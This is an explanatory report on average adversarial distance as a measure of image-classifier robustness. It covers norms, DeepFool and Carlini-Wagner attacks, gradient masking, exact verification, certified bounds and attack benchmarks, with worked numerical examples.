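# Average adversarial distance as a measure of robustness, and when it can rise without a loss of test accuracy

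## What is adversarial distance?

The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest deliberate change to it that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers usually report the average over many inputs, and they read a larger average as a sign of a more robust model.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes in a photograph as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its developers train it on labelled examples and check it on a separate test set. Test accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly.

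A classifier can have high test accuracy and still be easy to fool. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network classifies as a whale. After a very small, computed change to the pixels, the network classifies it as a turtle. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. An older method also got the network to answer "turtle" for the same photograph, but with a larger change. Adversarial distance is therefore defined by the *smallest* change that causes an error. Any successful attack shows that there is an error within some distance of the input, but only the smallest change gives the distance to the nearest error.

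Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The images that the network classifies as "whale" fill one region of this space, and those it classifies as "turtle" fill another. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. The adversarial distance of a correctly classified whale image is the distance from its point to the nearest place where the predicted class stops being "whale", whatever class lies on the other side.

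Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change. The two most common are L2, the Euclidean length of the change (square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares, take the square root), and L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change moves one value by 0.3, another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. Its L2 size is 0.5 and its L-infinity size is 0.4. If instead each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image moves by 0.01, the L-infinity size falls to 0.01, but the L2 size rises to about 0.55.

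So a distance means little unless its norm is stated. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) estimates the average for one ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at 0.146 in L2 and 0.0052 in L-infinity. The L-infinity figure is a little over one step on the 256-level scale that digital images use for each pixel value.

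Written out, the adversarial distance of an input x with true class y is

d(x) = the smallest ||r|| such that the classifier's answer at x + r is not y,

where r is the change and ||r|| is its size in the stated norm. The average adversarial distance is the sum of d(x) over the test set divided by the number of test inputs. (Some definitions also require x + r to be a valid image, with every pixel value in the permitted range. That rules out some changes, so it can only make the distance larger.)

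The name is not quite standard. Much of the literature calls the same average "robustness", and *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) uses "adversarial distance" for a score that predicts how hard it will be to change an input so that the model puts it in a chosen wrong class. That score depends on how many input features could help cause the misclassification, and it does not measure the length of any change.

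### The linear case

For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. With two classes, such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b the constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, so the decision boundary is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0. The shortest route from a point to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and here that direction is the direction of w. Moving a length t along it alters the score by t times ||w||, the L2 norm of the weights. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a length of

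|w·x + b| / ||w||.

For an image of two pixels, x = (0.9, 0.7), with weights w = (3, 4) and b = −3.5, the score is 2.7 + 2.8 − 3.5 = 2. The norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4. The nearest boundary point is (0.66, 0.38), where the score is 1.98 + 1.52 − 3.5 = 0. The answer switches only just beyond that point, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the changes they find 2% longer.

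In L-infinity, the smallest adversarial change instead moves both pixels by the same amount. The distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29.

If we multiply w and b by ten, the score of the same input becomes 27 + 28 − 35 = 20, ten times what it was. The norm of the weights is now 50, so the distance is still 20/50 = 0.4. The boundary has not moved, because the points where 30 times the first pixel plus 40 times the second equals 35 are the same points as before. If the model turns its scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, its stated confidence in this answer rises from 88% to more than 99.9999%, yet an attacker needs exactly the same change to overturn it. Tanay and Griffin (2018) show in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* that the score is the signed distance multiplied by ||w||, so a high score alone is not evidence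 of a large distance.

This matters because weight decay, a very common training technique, shrinks the weights during training. In its basic form, it is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty on the weights. Weight decay is a kind of regularisation, which is any addition to training that discourages some solutions, usually to reduce overfitting and improve performance on new data. A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training data that do not carry over to new data, so it does better on the training set than on the test set.

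Tanay and Griffin illustrate the connection with a training set that contains one noisy point. Without the penalty, a linear classifier tilts its boundary to classify that point correctly, which brings the boundary close to ordinary images. With a large enough penalty, the classifier misclassifies the noisy point and its boundary stays farther from the ordinary images. The distance grows because training produces a different boundary. Shrinking w and b together after training would leave the boundary, and therefore the distance, unchanged.

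Neural networks have curved decision boundaries in many dimensions, with no simple formula for the distance from an input to the boundary. Researchers therefore estimate the distance with attacks, which are algorithms that search for small changes to the input that cause an error.

### Where the measure comes from

Average adversarial distance dates from the first work on adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to a variety of photographs so that a network classified them all as ostriches. For models trained on handwritten digits, they also reported training error, test error and "average minimum distortion", the average change needed to reduce training accuracy to 0%. They measured each change as a root mean square per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of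 the number of pixels. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, that square root is 28, so a distortion of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 distance of 2.8.

Researchers soon tried to increase this measure through training. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed a training penalty and judged it by whether the adversarial examples Szegedy's method found against the trained network had higher distortion.

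Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, formally defined average adversarial distance as the expected L2 length of the smallest change that switches the classifier's answer. They used a toy problem to show that equally accurate classifiers can have very different average distances. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the vertical class and very slightly darker in the horizontal class. One classifier adds up the pixels to measure total brightness, and another multiplies pairs of pixels to detect the line's direction. Both classify every image correctly, but for images of four pixels and a brightness shift of 0.05, the first has an average distance of 0.1 and the second about 0.71. The second distance is larger because switching that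 classifier's answer requires a change to the line itself, whereas a tiny change in overall brightness is enough to switch the first's.

A classifier can also be robust but inaccurate. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is useless, yet perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its answer. This is the basic reason for always reading the average adversarial distance alongside accuracy.

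Later in 2015, *DeepFool* applied the measure to large image networks, but divided each distance by the L2 norm of the input before averaging over the test set. (The two-pixel image above has a norm of 1.14, so its distance of 0.4 would enter the average as 0.35.) The average was 0.2 for a small handwritten-digit network with 1% test error, and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs. On average, a change with about one five-hundredth the norm of the image was enough to change GoogLeNet's classification. These ratios are not in the same units as ordinary average distances, so the two should not be compared.

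In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) describe the average minimum distance as one of the original definitions of adversarial robustness. Siedel and colleagues found that the evaluations of most defences now omit it and report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under every change up to a stated size.

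### Inputs that are already wrong

In the cases so far, the classifier labels the unaltered input correctly. On almost any real test set it gets some inputs wrong, and researchers have dealt with those inputs in four ways. Suppose a classifier gets four of five test inputs right, at distances of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 from the boundary, and gets the fifth wrong, 0.10 away on the wrong side.

| Treatment of the misclassified input | Calculation | Average |
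|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | (1.20 + 0) / 5 | 0.24 |
| Give it a negative distance | (1.20 − 0.10) / 5 | 0.22 |
| Leave it out | 1.20 / 4 | 0.30 |
| Measure the distance to any change of answer | (1.20 + 0.10) / 5 | 0.26 |

If adversarial distance is defined by reference to the true class, a misclassified input has a distance of zero, because no change is needed to make the answer wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define the smallest change this way in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the permitted size of change, therefore starts at the test accuracy rather than at 100%. In this report, "average adversarial distance" without qualification means the version that counts misclassified inputs as zero.

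Tanay and Griffin include negative distances in their average over the training set. This simplifies the algebra for linear classifiers, but when the two classes are equally large, the average does not depend on b. If the boundary shifts towards one class, every input in the other class gains exactly the distance that every input in the first class loses. The boundary can therefore move entirely past one of the classes, reducing accuracy to 50%, without changing the signed average.

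Leaving out misclassified images is the simplest choice for someone studying the attacks themselves. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) drew images at random and rejected the misclassified ones until it had enough that were classified correctly.

Fawzi and colleagues, *DeepFool*, and *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) all define adversarial distance using any change in the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. As Etmann and colleagues point out, this definition needs no true labels, so one can compute the distance on unlabelled data. But a confidently wrong answer, far from the boundary, raises the average just as a right one would.

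It can be hard to tell which version a paper has used. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, list Szegedy's paper among those that count any change of answer, while Fawzi and colleagues read it as measuring the change needed to *misclassify* every input. Szegedy's own description of the average favours Fawzi's reading, because an image the model already gets wrong needs no change to bring accuracy to 0%. Siedel and colleagues use two versions in one paper. Their formal definition counts any change of answer, but their plots put misclassified images at zero.

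For any dataset, the any-change average is at least as large as the zero average, which is at least as large as the signed average. The zero average also always equals the leave-out average multiplied by the test accuracy (in the example, 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24). The leave-out average will usually be the highest of the four, because misclassified inputs tend to be close to the boundary. *RAT* (2025), which uses distance to the boundary to detect errors, reports smaller distances for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones across several networks and datasets.

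Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the rival definitions of an adversarial example nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what the image really shows. That seems right for a digit classifier with 1% error, but it is a much less safe assumption for a network that misclassifies a third of its test images, or when comparing two models with different accuracies. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) uses separate symbols for the expected distance to a wrong answer and the expected distance to a changed one, and warns that confusing such definitions has led to claims in the literature that only appear to contradict each other.

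## How is the distance measured on a real network?

To estimate the average adversarial distance of a real network, researchers run an attack on each test image, record the size of the smallest change it finds that causes an error, and average these sizes. Each size is an upper bound on the true distance, because the attack may miss a nearer error. A weak attack therefore produces an average that is too high and makes the network look more robust than it is.

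The exact distance is hard to compute because there are many cases to check. Most image networks contain many ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no ReLU's input changes sign, the network is linear, and the formula for a linear classifier gives the distance to the boundary. But changing the image switches some units on and others off, and each on-off pattern has its own linear formula. A network with only 72 ReLUs has up to 2^72 patterns, or about 5 × 10^21. Most of them never occur near a given image, but an exact method has to establish that. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, note that the underlying verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

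### DeepFool

The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applies the linear formula over and over. With two classes, let f(x) be the network's score. The search has three steps:

1. At the current point x_i, compute the score and its gradient ∇f(x_i), which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value.
2. Treat the score as if it were linear with those rates of change, and find the shortest step that would bring it to zero:

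   r_i = −f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ||∇f(x_i)||²

3. Move to x_(i+1) = x_i + r_i. If the network's answer has not switched, go back to step 1.

The sum of the steps is the estimated smallest change. On a linear classifier, the first step lands exactly on the boundary.

For an example with a curved boundary, suppose the score of a two-pixel image is the sum of the squared pixel values minus 1. The boundary is then part of a circle of radius 1. At (0.9, 0.7) the score is 0.81 + 0.49 − 1 = 0.30 and the gradient is (1.8, 1.4), so the first step has length 0.30/√5.2 = 0.1316. That leaves a score of 0.017, and a second step adds 0.0086. The total is 0.1401, and the true distance is √1.3 − 1 = 0.1402. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it. This often happens on real networks too, which is why the final change is lengthened by 2%.

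With more than two classes, DeepFool compares the current class with every other class. It divides the gap between the two scores by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients, and steps towards the class with the smallest result. It repeats the comparison at every step, so the target class can change. For L-infinity distances, it divides by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gradient difference instead, and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount.

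Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and the average distances (relative to the norm of the image) were almost the same, at 0.023 and 0.024. But DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the boundary point nearest to the original image, because each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point.

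The same paper shows how much a cruder attack can overstate the distance. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the training loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest step size that fooled each network on 90% of images. For GoogLeNet, the average relative distance was 0.047, about 25 times DeepFool's 0.0019. Part of the gap arises because one step size has to serve all the images, and because changing every pixel equally makes the L2 distance larger than necessary. In L-infinity, where equal changes are the natural choice, the one-step distances were still about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

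An attack that overestimated every distance by the same factor would do little harm when comparing two models, because the ratio of their distances would still be correct. To see whether this held, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images altered by the one-step method. After each pass through the data, they measured its robustness with both the one-step method and DeepFool, each relative to its own starting value. The one-step measurements exaggerated the effect of the extra training. They also failed to show a fall in the average distance after the first pass, which DeepFool detected. A poor attack can therefore give the wrong result even on whether a training method has improved robustness.

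### The Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool stops as soon as the answer switches. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced keeps looking for a smaller change. It picks a wrong class t and searches for the change r that minimises

||r||² + c · max(max Z_i(x + r) − Z_t(x + r), 0),

where Z_i is the network's raw score for class i, before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the inner maximum runs over all classes other than t. The term after c measures how far class t trails the leading class, and it is zero once t has caught up. The constant c sets how much a failure to reach class t counts against the size of the change.

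The linear example from the previous section shows how c affects the attack. The correct class leads by 2, and moving a distance s straight towards the boundary reduces the lead by 5s, so the attack minimises s² + c(2 − 5s) for s up to 0.4. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at s = 0.25, short of the boundary, so the attack fails. With c at 0.16 or more, the minimum is at s = 0.4, the true distance to the boundary.

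On a curved network, a large c causes a different problem. The early steps move towards the easiest error and give too little weight to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. When they compared different objectives, they used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They also suggest starting from several random points near the image, because gradient descent can settle at a point where every small move gives a worse result, even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

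Researchers estimate the adversarial distance by running the attack against every wrong class and keeping the smallest change. On 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 distance of 1.36, compared with 2.11 for their own version of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.17 and 0.85. Both attacks fooled the networks on every image, so a 100% success rate is not evidence that an attack finds the nearest errors.

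When an attack fails on some images, the average distance usually covers only the images on which it succeeded. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the term after c. When they aimed at the most difficult wrong class for each image, a version based on probabilities had an average distance of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the best version. But it succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easier ones, while the best version succeeded on all of them. An average over successes alone can therefore be lower than the true average, so readers need to see the success rate next to it.

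### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both follow gradients, so they work only if the gradients help to find adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the term "gradient masking" for cases where a network's gradients do not help in this way. The estimated distance then goes up because the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist, even though the boundary may not have moved at all.

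*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists several ways to mask gradients: using layers that round pixel values or compress the image as a JPEG, making the gradient vanish numerically, and reshaping the loss in a small region around each data point.

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of a reported gain in average distance that largely disappeared under a stronger attack. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) defined robustness as the average size of the smallest change that causes misclassification. They also required that a defence not reduce accuracy, and they ruled out weight decay because they expected it to make networks underfit the data.

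The method trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the ordinary labels, but divides its scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second trains at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as its labels. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

The results looked strong. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. With a suitable temperature, the average minimum number of input values an attacker had to change rose by 790% for one network and 556% for the other. Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10^30, and they attributed the gain in robustness to this.

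The attack failed because the gradients were tiny. The second network divides its scores by the temperature T during training, so it learns scores about T times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner compared an ordinary network with one distilled at T = 100, and found that the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, these larger scores produce probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. Papernot's attack used the gradient of the probabilities, so it had no direction to follow. Multiplying the weights of a linear classifier by ten has the same effect, making the model far more confident without moving the boundary.

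Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke the defence by modifying an existing attack, mainly by scaling the scores back down. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of the 784. Their new attacks, which use the raw scores, then succeeded on every image, changing only 19 pixels on average. The table gives the new attacks' average distances when the target was a wrong class chosen at random, where L0 is the number of pixels changed.

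| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. Their evidence is good for MNIST, where they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average L2 distance, although the success rate of an older attack fell rapidly as the temperature rose. The CIFAR-10 increases are harder to dismiss, because Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their own distilled networks and found a similar pattern. The average L2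 distance to the nearest wrong class rose by 3% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Distillation may well move the boundary a little on CIFAR-10, but the increase in distance is far smaller than the factor of six or nine that the original figures suggested.

An estimated distance can be checked without gradients from the defended network by testing that network on adversarial examples made for another one. Such examples often transfer between networks, especially if the first network misclassifies them with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an undefended network and found that they also fooled the distilled one, though they had to be more extreme than those needed to fool a second ordinary network. If a defended model has a large estimated distance but small changes made for another model fool it, the estimate is too large.

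### Exact distances on small networks

For small networks, a verifier can show how much an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used one called Reluplex, which takes an image and a distance and either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance or produces one. They started from the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and ran a binary search until the proven lower bound was within 0.001 of the distance to the closest example found.

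Their network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They took 10 digits and targeted each of the 9 wrong labels for every digit, which gave 90 cases. With distance measured in L-infinity, the verifier finished in 38 of them. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average proved minimum was 0.038. The minimum was about 12% below the attack's distance on average, but in many cases the gap was 30% or 40%, usually because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and got stuck. Starting from random nearby points did not help much.

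A 12% error is small next to the errors from weak attacks, but the error across all 90 cases may be larger. The attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063, so the 52 unfinished cases must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the average for the finished ones. No one knows how close the attack came to the true minimum distance in those harder cases.

The researchers also tested a network of the same design after adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples labelled with their correct classes. On the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Using the attack's estimates alone, the factor would have been 4.3 (from 0.042 to 0.18). The attack overestimated the distances for both networks by about the same proportion, so the comparison between them was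 sound in this case. Although the average rose, the exact minimum distance fell in 7 of the 35 cases after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact measurement two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They write the whole network as a list of linear constraints, with an on-off variable for each ReLU. Suppose a ReLU's input z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then has to satisfy

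y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. If a = 0, these constraints force y to be 0, and if a = 1, they force y to equal z, which is exactly how a ReLU behaves. A standard solver then finds the smallest change to the image that satisfies all the constraints and produces a wrong answer. If the limits show that z cannot change sign, the unit needs no on-off variable, so tight limits save a great deal of work.

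With this method, Tjeng and colleagues computed the true mean minimum distance for 100 MNIST images on small networks. They could also check whether an error exists within one fixed distance, an easier question, on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. These larger networks were easier to check because they had been trained for robustness. In one network trained this way, only about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs could switch on or off when each pixel moved by at most 0.1.

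They checked projected gradient descent, a common attack that takes repeated small steps and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds the permitted size. On a network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.1, the attack found errors for 4.11% of test images, and the true figure was 4.38%. On a network trained to withstand changes of 0.4, it found errors for 39.22%, and the true figure was 48.98%. The attack was most likely to miss an error when the nearest one lay close to the permitted limit. So although the error of the Carlini-Wagner attack was about the same for two small networks, other attacks can overestimate the robustness of a more robust model by more than that of a less robust one.

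### Lower bounds

On networks too large for exact measurement, researchers can try to prove that no error exists within a certain distance of an image. The largest distance they can prove is called a certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the adversarial distance. The true distance lies between this bound and the smallest change with which an attack has caused an error, so the closer these two values are, the more precisely the distance is known.

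One way to obtain such a bound is to limit how steep the network can be. Let f_c be the score of the predicted class and f_j the score of a rival. Suppose that, anywhere in a region around the image, the lead f_c − f_j changes by at most L_j for each unit of distance. A lead of f_c(x) − f_j(x) cannot vanish before the input has moved by

(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j.

The smallest of these values over all the rivals is a lower bound on the distance, as long as it is no larger than the region's radius. For a linear classifier, L_j is the norm of the weights, and the bound equals the true distance. For a nonlinear classifier, L_j must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the region, even if that slope occurs far from the shortest route to the boundary. In the circular example above, the steepest slope within 0.15 of the image is 2.58, so the bound is 0.30/2.58 = 0.116, while the true distance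 is 0.140.

On real networks the shortfall is often much larger. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact distances with the lower bounds from several certification methods, and in L-infinity the best bound was less than half the true minimum. The gap grew with the depth of the network. A low certified radius may therefore reflect the weakness of the proof rather than of the model. (Randomized smoothing, which the next section takes up, gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence instead of a certainty.)

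The CLEVER score, from Weng and colleagues, uses the formula above but estimates L_j instead of proving a limit on it, so the score is not a certified radius. The algorithm picks batches of random points around the image (500 batches of 1,024 points in the main experiments), measures the steepness at each point, and records the highest value in each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution to these values and takes the upper end of that distribution as the steepest possible slope. This makes CLEVER practical for large networks, and the score does not depend on any particular attack. But if the true slope is steeper than the estimate somewhere the samples missed, the score will be too high.

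In Weng and colleagues' own results, an attack sometimes found a change smaller than the score, which would be impossible if the score were a true lower bound. On Inception-v3, a large network for photographs, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a smaller L2 change for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other large networks, it did so for at most 4%. On one MNIST network with a modified type of ReLU, even the average score was too high. For random target classes, it was 2.57, while the average change found by the attack was 1.92.

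Gradient masking makes the problem worse. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that it inflates the CLEVER score, and objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that the score is computed from the network's raw outputs, which avoids the masking caused by defensive distillation, and that sampling many points is likely to reach beyond any small masked region. This is a fair defence of CLEVER as an estimate, but it does not prove that the score is a bound. The paper also accepts that layers which round the pixel values need separate treatment. Rounding turns the network's output into a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so random samples would suggest that the network is perfectly flat.

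### Which attacks come closest?

For large networks, the measured average distance still depends mostly on the choice of attack. Papers that introduce new attacks usually give evidence that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different models, different amounts of computation and sometimes faulty code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a large set of photographs.

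Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image, where each run of the network and each gradient calculation counted as one query. The benchmark kept the smallest successful change an attack found within that limit, even if the attack would have returned a later, larger one. It covered minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change, and fixed-budget attacks, which search for an error within a set distance. For each fixed-budget attack, the benchmark searched for the smallest distance at which it succeeded.

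The true distances for these models are unknown, so Cinà and colleagues compared each attack with the best of the pool: for every image, the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. They turned this comparison into a score. Let A be the model's test accuracy, M the largest best-of-pool distance for any image, D the attack's average distance (counting anything above M as M), and D* the best-of-pool average. The score is

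(A·M − D) / (A·M − D*).

The score is 1 if the attack always matches the best of the pool, and 0 if it never finds an error within M. The final ranking uses the average score over all the models for a dataset.

An attack can score highly even when its average distance has a sizeable error. Suppose a perfectly accurate model has M = 0.5 and a best-of-pool average of 0.10, and an attack gives an average of 0.12. The attack's score is 0.38/0.40, or 95%, although its average is 20% too high.

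The attacks with the highest scores were as follows. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values.

| Norm | Highest on CIFAR-10 | Highest on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD |
| L2 | DDN and APGD (both 92.9%) | DDN |
| L-infinity | APGD, targeted version (97.6%) | APGD, targeted version |

In a later summary of the benchmark, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names the same four attacks, σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, as consistently the best. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so an attack can be good at finding minimum distances without being designed for it. Nearly all the leading attacks use only the gradient's direction, not its size, and shorten their steps as they go. Ignoring the size should also help against defences that merely shrink the gradient, as long as the gradient does not round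 to exactly zero.

DeepFool was among the worst performers, with L2 scores on CIFAR-10 of 40.6% and 32.3% in two software libraries. The first version used only about 510 of its 2,000 queries on average, because DeepFool stops at the first error it finds instead of searching for a closer one. It remains useful for a quick estimate, but average distances measured with DeepFool alone are probably too high. The Carlini-Wagner attack did not make the top five for L2, but the benchmark had to cut its search short because its default settings call for far more than 2,000 queries.

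Results depended on the software as well as the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in L1 with its original code and about 26% in a widely available library. The library version restarted the search five times instead of once, so it used up its queries before trying smaller distances. Two studies using the same attack may therefore report quite different distances for the same model.

No single attack matched the best of the pool in every case, so running several and keeping the smallest change for each image gives a better estimate than any one attack. The estimate is still an upper bound on the true distance. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so the estimate will also be too high if a model masks its gradients well enough to defeat them all.

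## What does the average show, and what does it hide?

If misclassified inputs count as zero, the average adversarial distance equals the area under the robustness curve. The average therefore combines a model's robustness to changes of every size into one number, and models with very different curves can have the same average.

To see why the two are equal, take a test set of n inputs. An input with distance d(x) counts as correct at every permitted size below d(x) and as wrong from there on. It adds a strip of height 1/n and length d(x) to the area under the curve. Together, the strips have an area of

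[d(x_1) + d(x_2) + ... + d(x_n)] / n,

which is the average distance. Suppose three inputs have distances of 0, 1 and 2. Robust accuracy is 2/3 for sizes between 0 and 1, 1/3 between 1 and 2, and zero after that. The area is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the average is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the same result for a whole distribution of inputs and notes that the area may be infinite. For example, if errors are judged by the original label, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has an infinite adversarial distance on every input it gets right.

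### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose model A has a distance of 0.5 on every test input, while model B has a distance of 0.1 on half the inputs and 1.1 on the other half. Both classify every unaltered input correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10th percentile of distance | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy at size 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
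| Robust accuracy at size 0.7 | 0% | 50% |

Replacing A with B raises the average distance by 20% without lowering test accuracy, but an attacker who can make changes of size 0.3 now succeeds on half the inputs instead of none. Checking test accuracy does not reveal this, because test accuracy is only the height of the curve at size zero and does not measure how quickly the curve falls from there.

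Adding 0.1 to one input's distance raises the average by the same amount whether the input was far from the boundary or almost on it. Deep Defense, a training method described in a later section, weights inputs unequally to counter this. But an attacker can choose the inputs closest to the boundary. Mahloujifar and colleagues define a measure for this case, the average change needed to raise the error rate to a chosen level when the attacker leaves the other inputs unchanged. To bring A down to 50% accuracy, the attacker must change half the inputs by 0.5, an average of 0.25 over the whole test set. The same attack on B needs an average change of only 0.05, even though B takes a larger average change than A to defeat on every input.

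Percentiles show some of what the mean hides. The 10th percentile of the distances is the perturbation size at which robust accuracy falls to 90%, and the median is the size at which it falls to 50%. A few enormous distances, or a few inputs on which every attack fails, barely affect the median. But the median doesn't help in comparing A with B, because any number from 0.1 to 1.1 is a median for B, and the usual convention of taking the midpoint gives 0.6, the same as the mean. If slightly more than half of B's inputs had a distance of 0.1, the median would drop to 0.1. The median also doesn't measure how small the smallest distances are. In model A, the distance could fall from 0.5 to 0.01 on 49% of the inputs without changing the median.

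Low percentiles are better than the average at exposing inputs with small adversarial distances, as long as they lie above the error rate. A misclassified input has distance zero, so for a model with 85% test accuracy, the 10th percentile is zero however robust the model is on the inputs it classifies correctly.

If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every size, its mean and all its percentiles are at least as high too, so the choice of summary can affect the ranking only when the curves cross.

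### Other ways to measure the area

Several published robustness scores are versions of the same area. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measures it only up to a chosen maximum perturbation size. This is equivalent to averaging the distances with every distance above the maximum replaced by the maximum, so a few very robust inputs can no longer dominate the average. With a maximum of 0.5, A would score 0.5 and B only 0.3.

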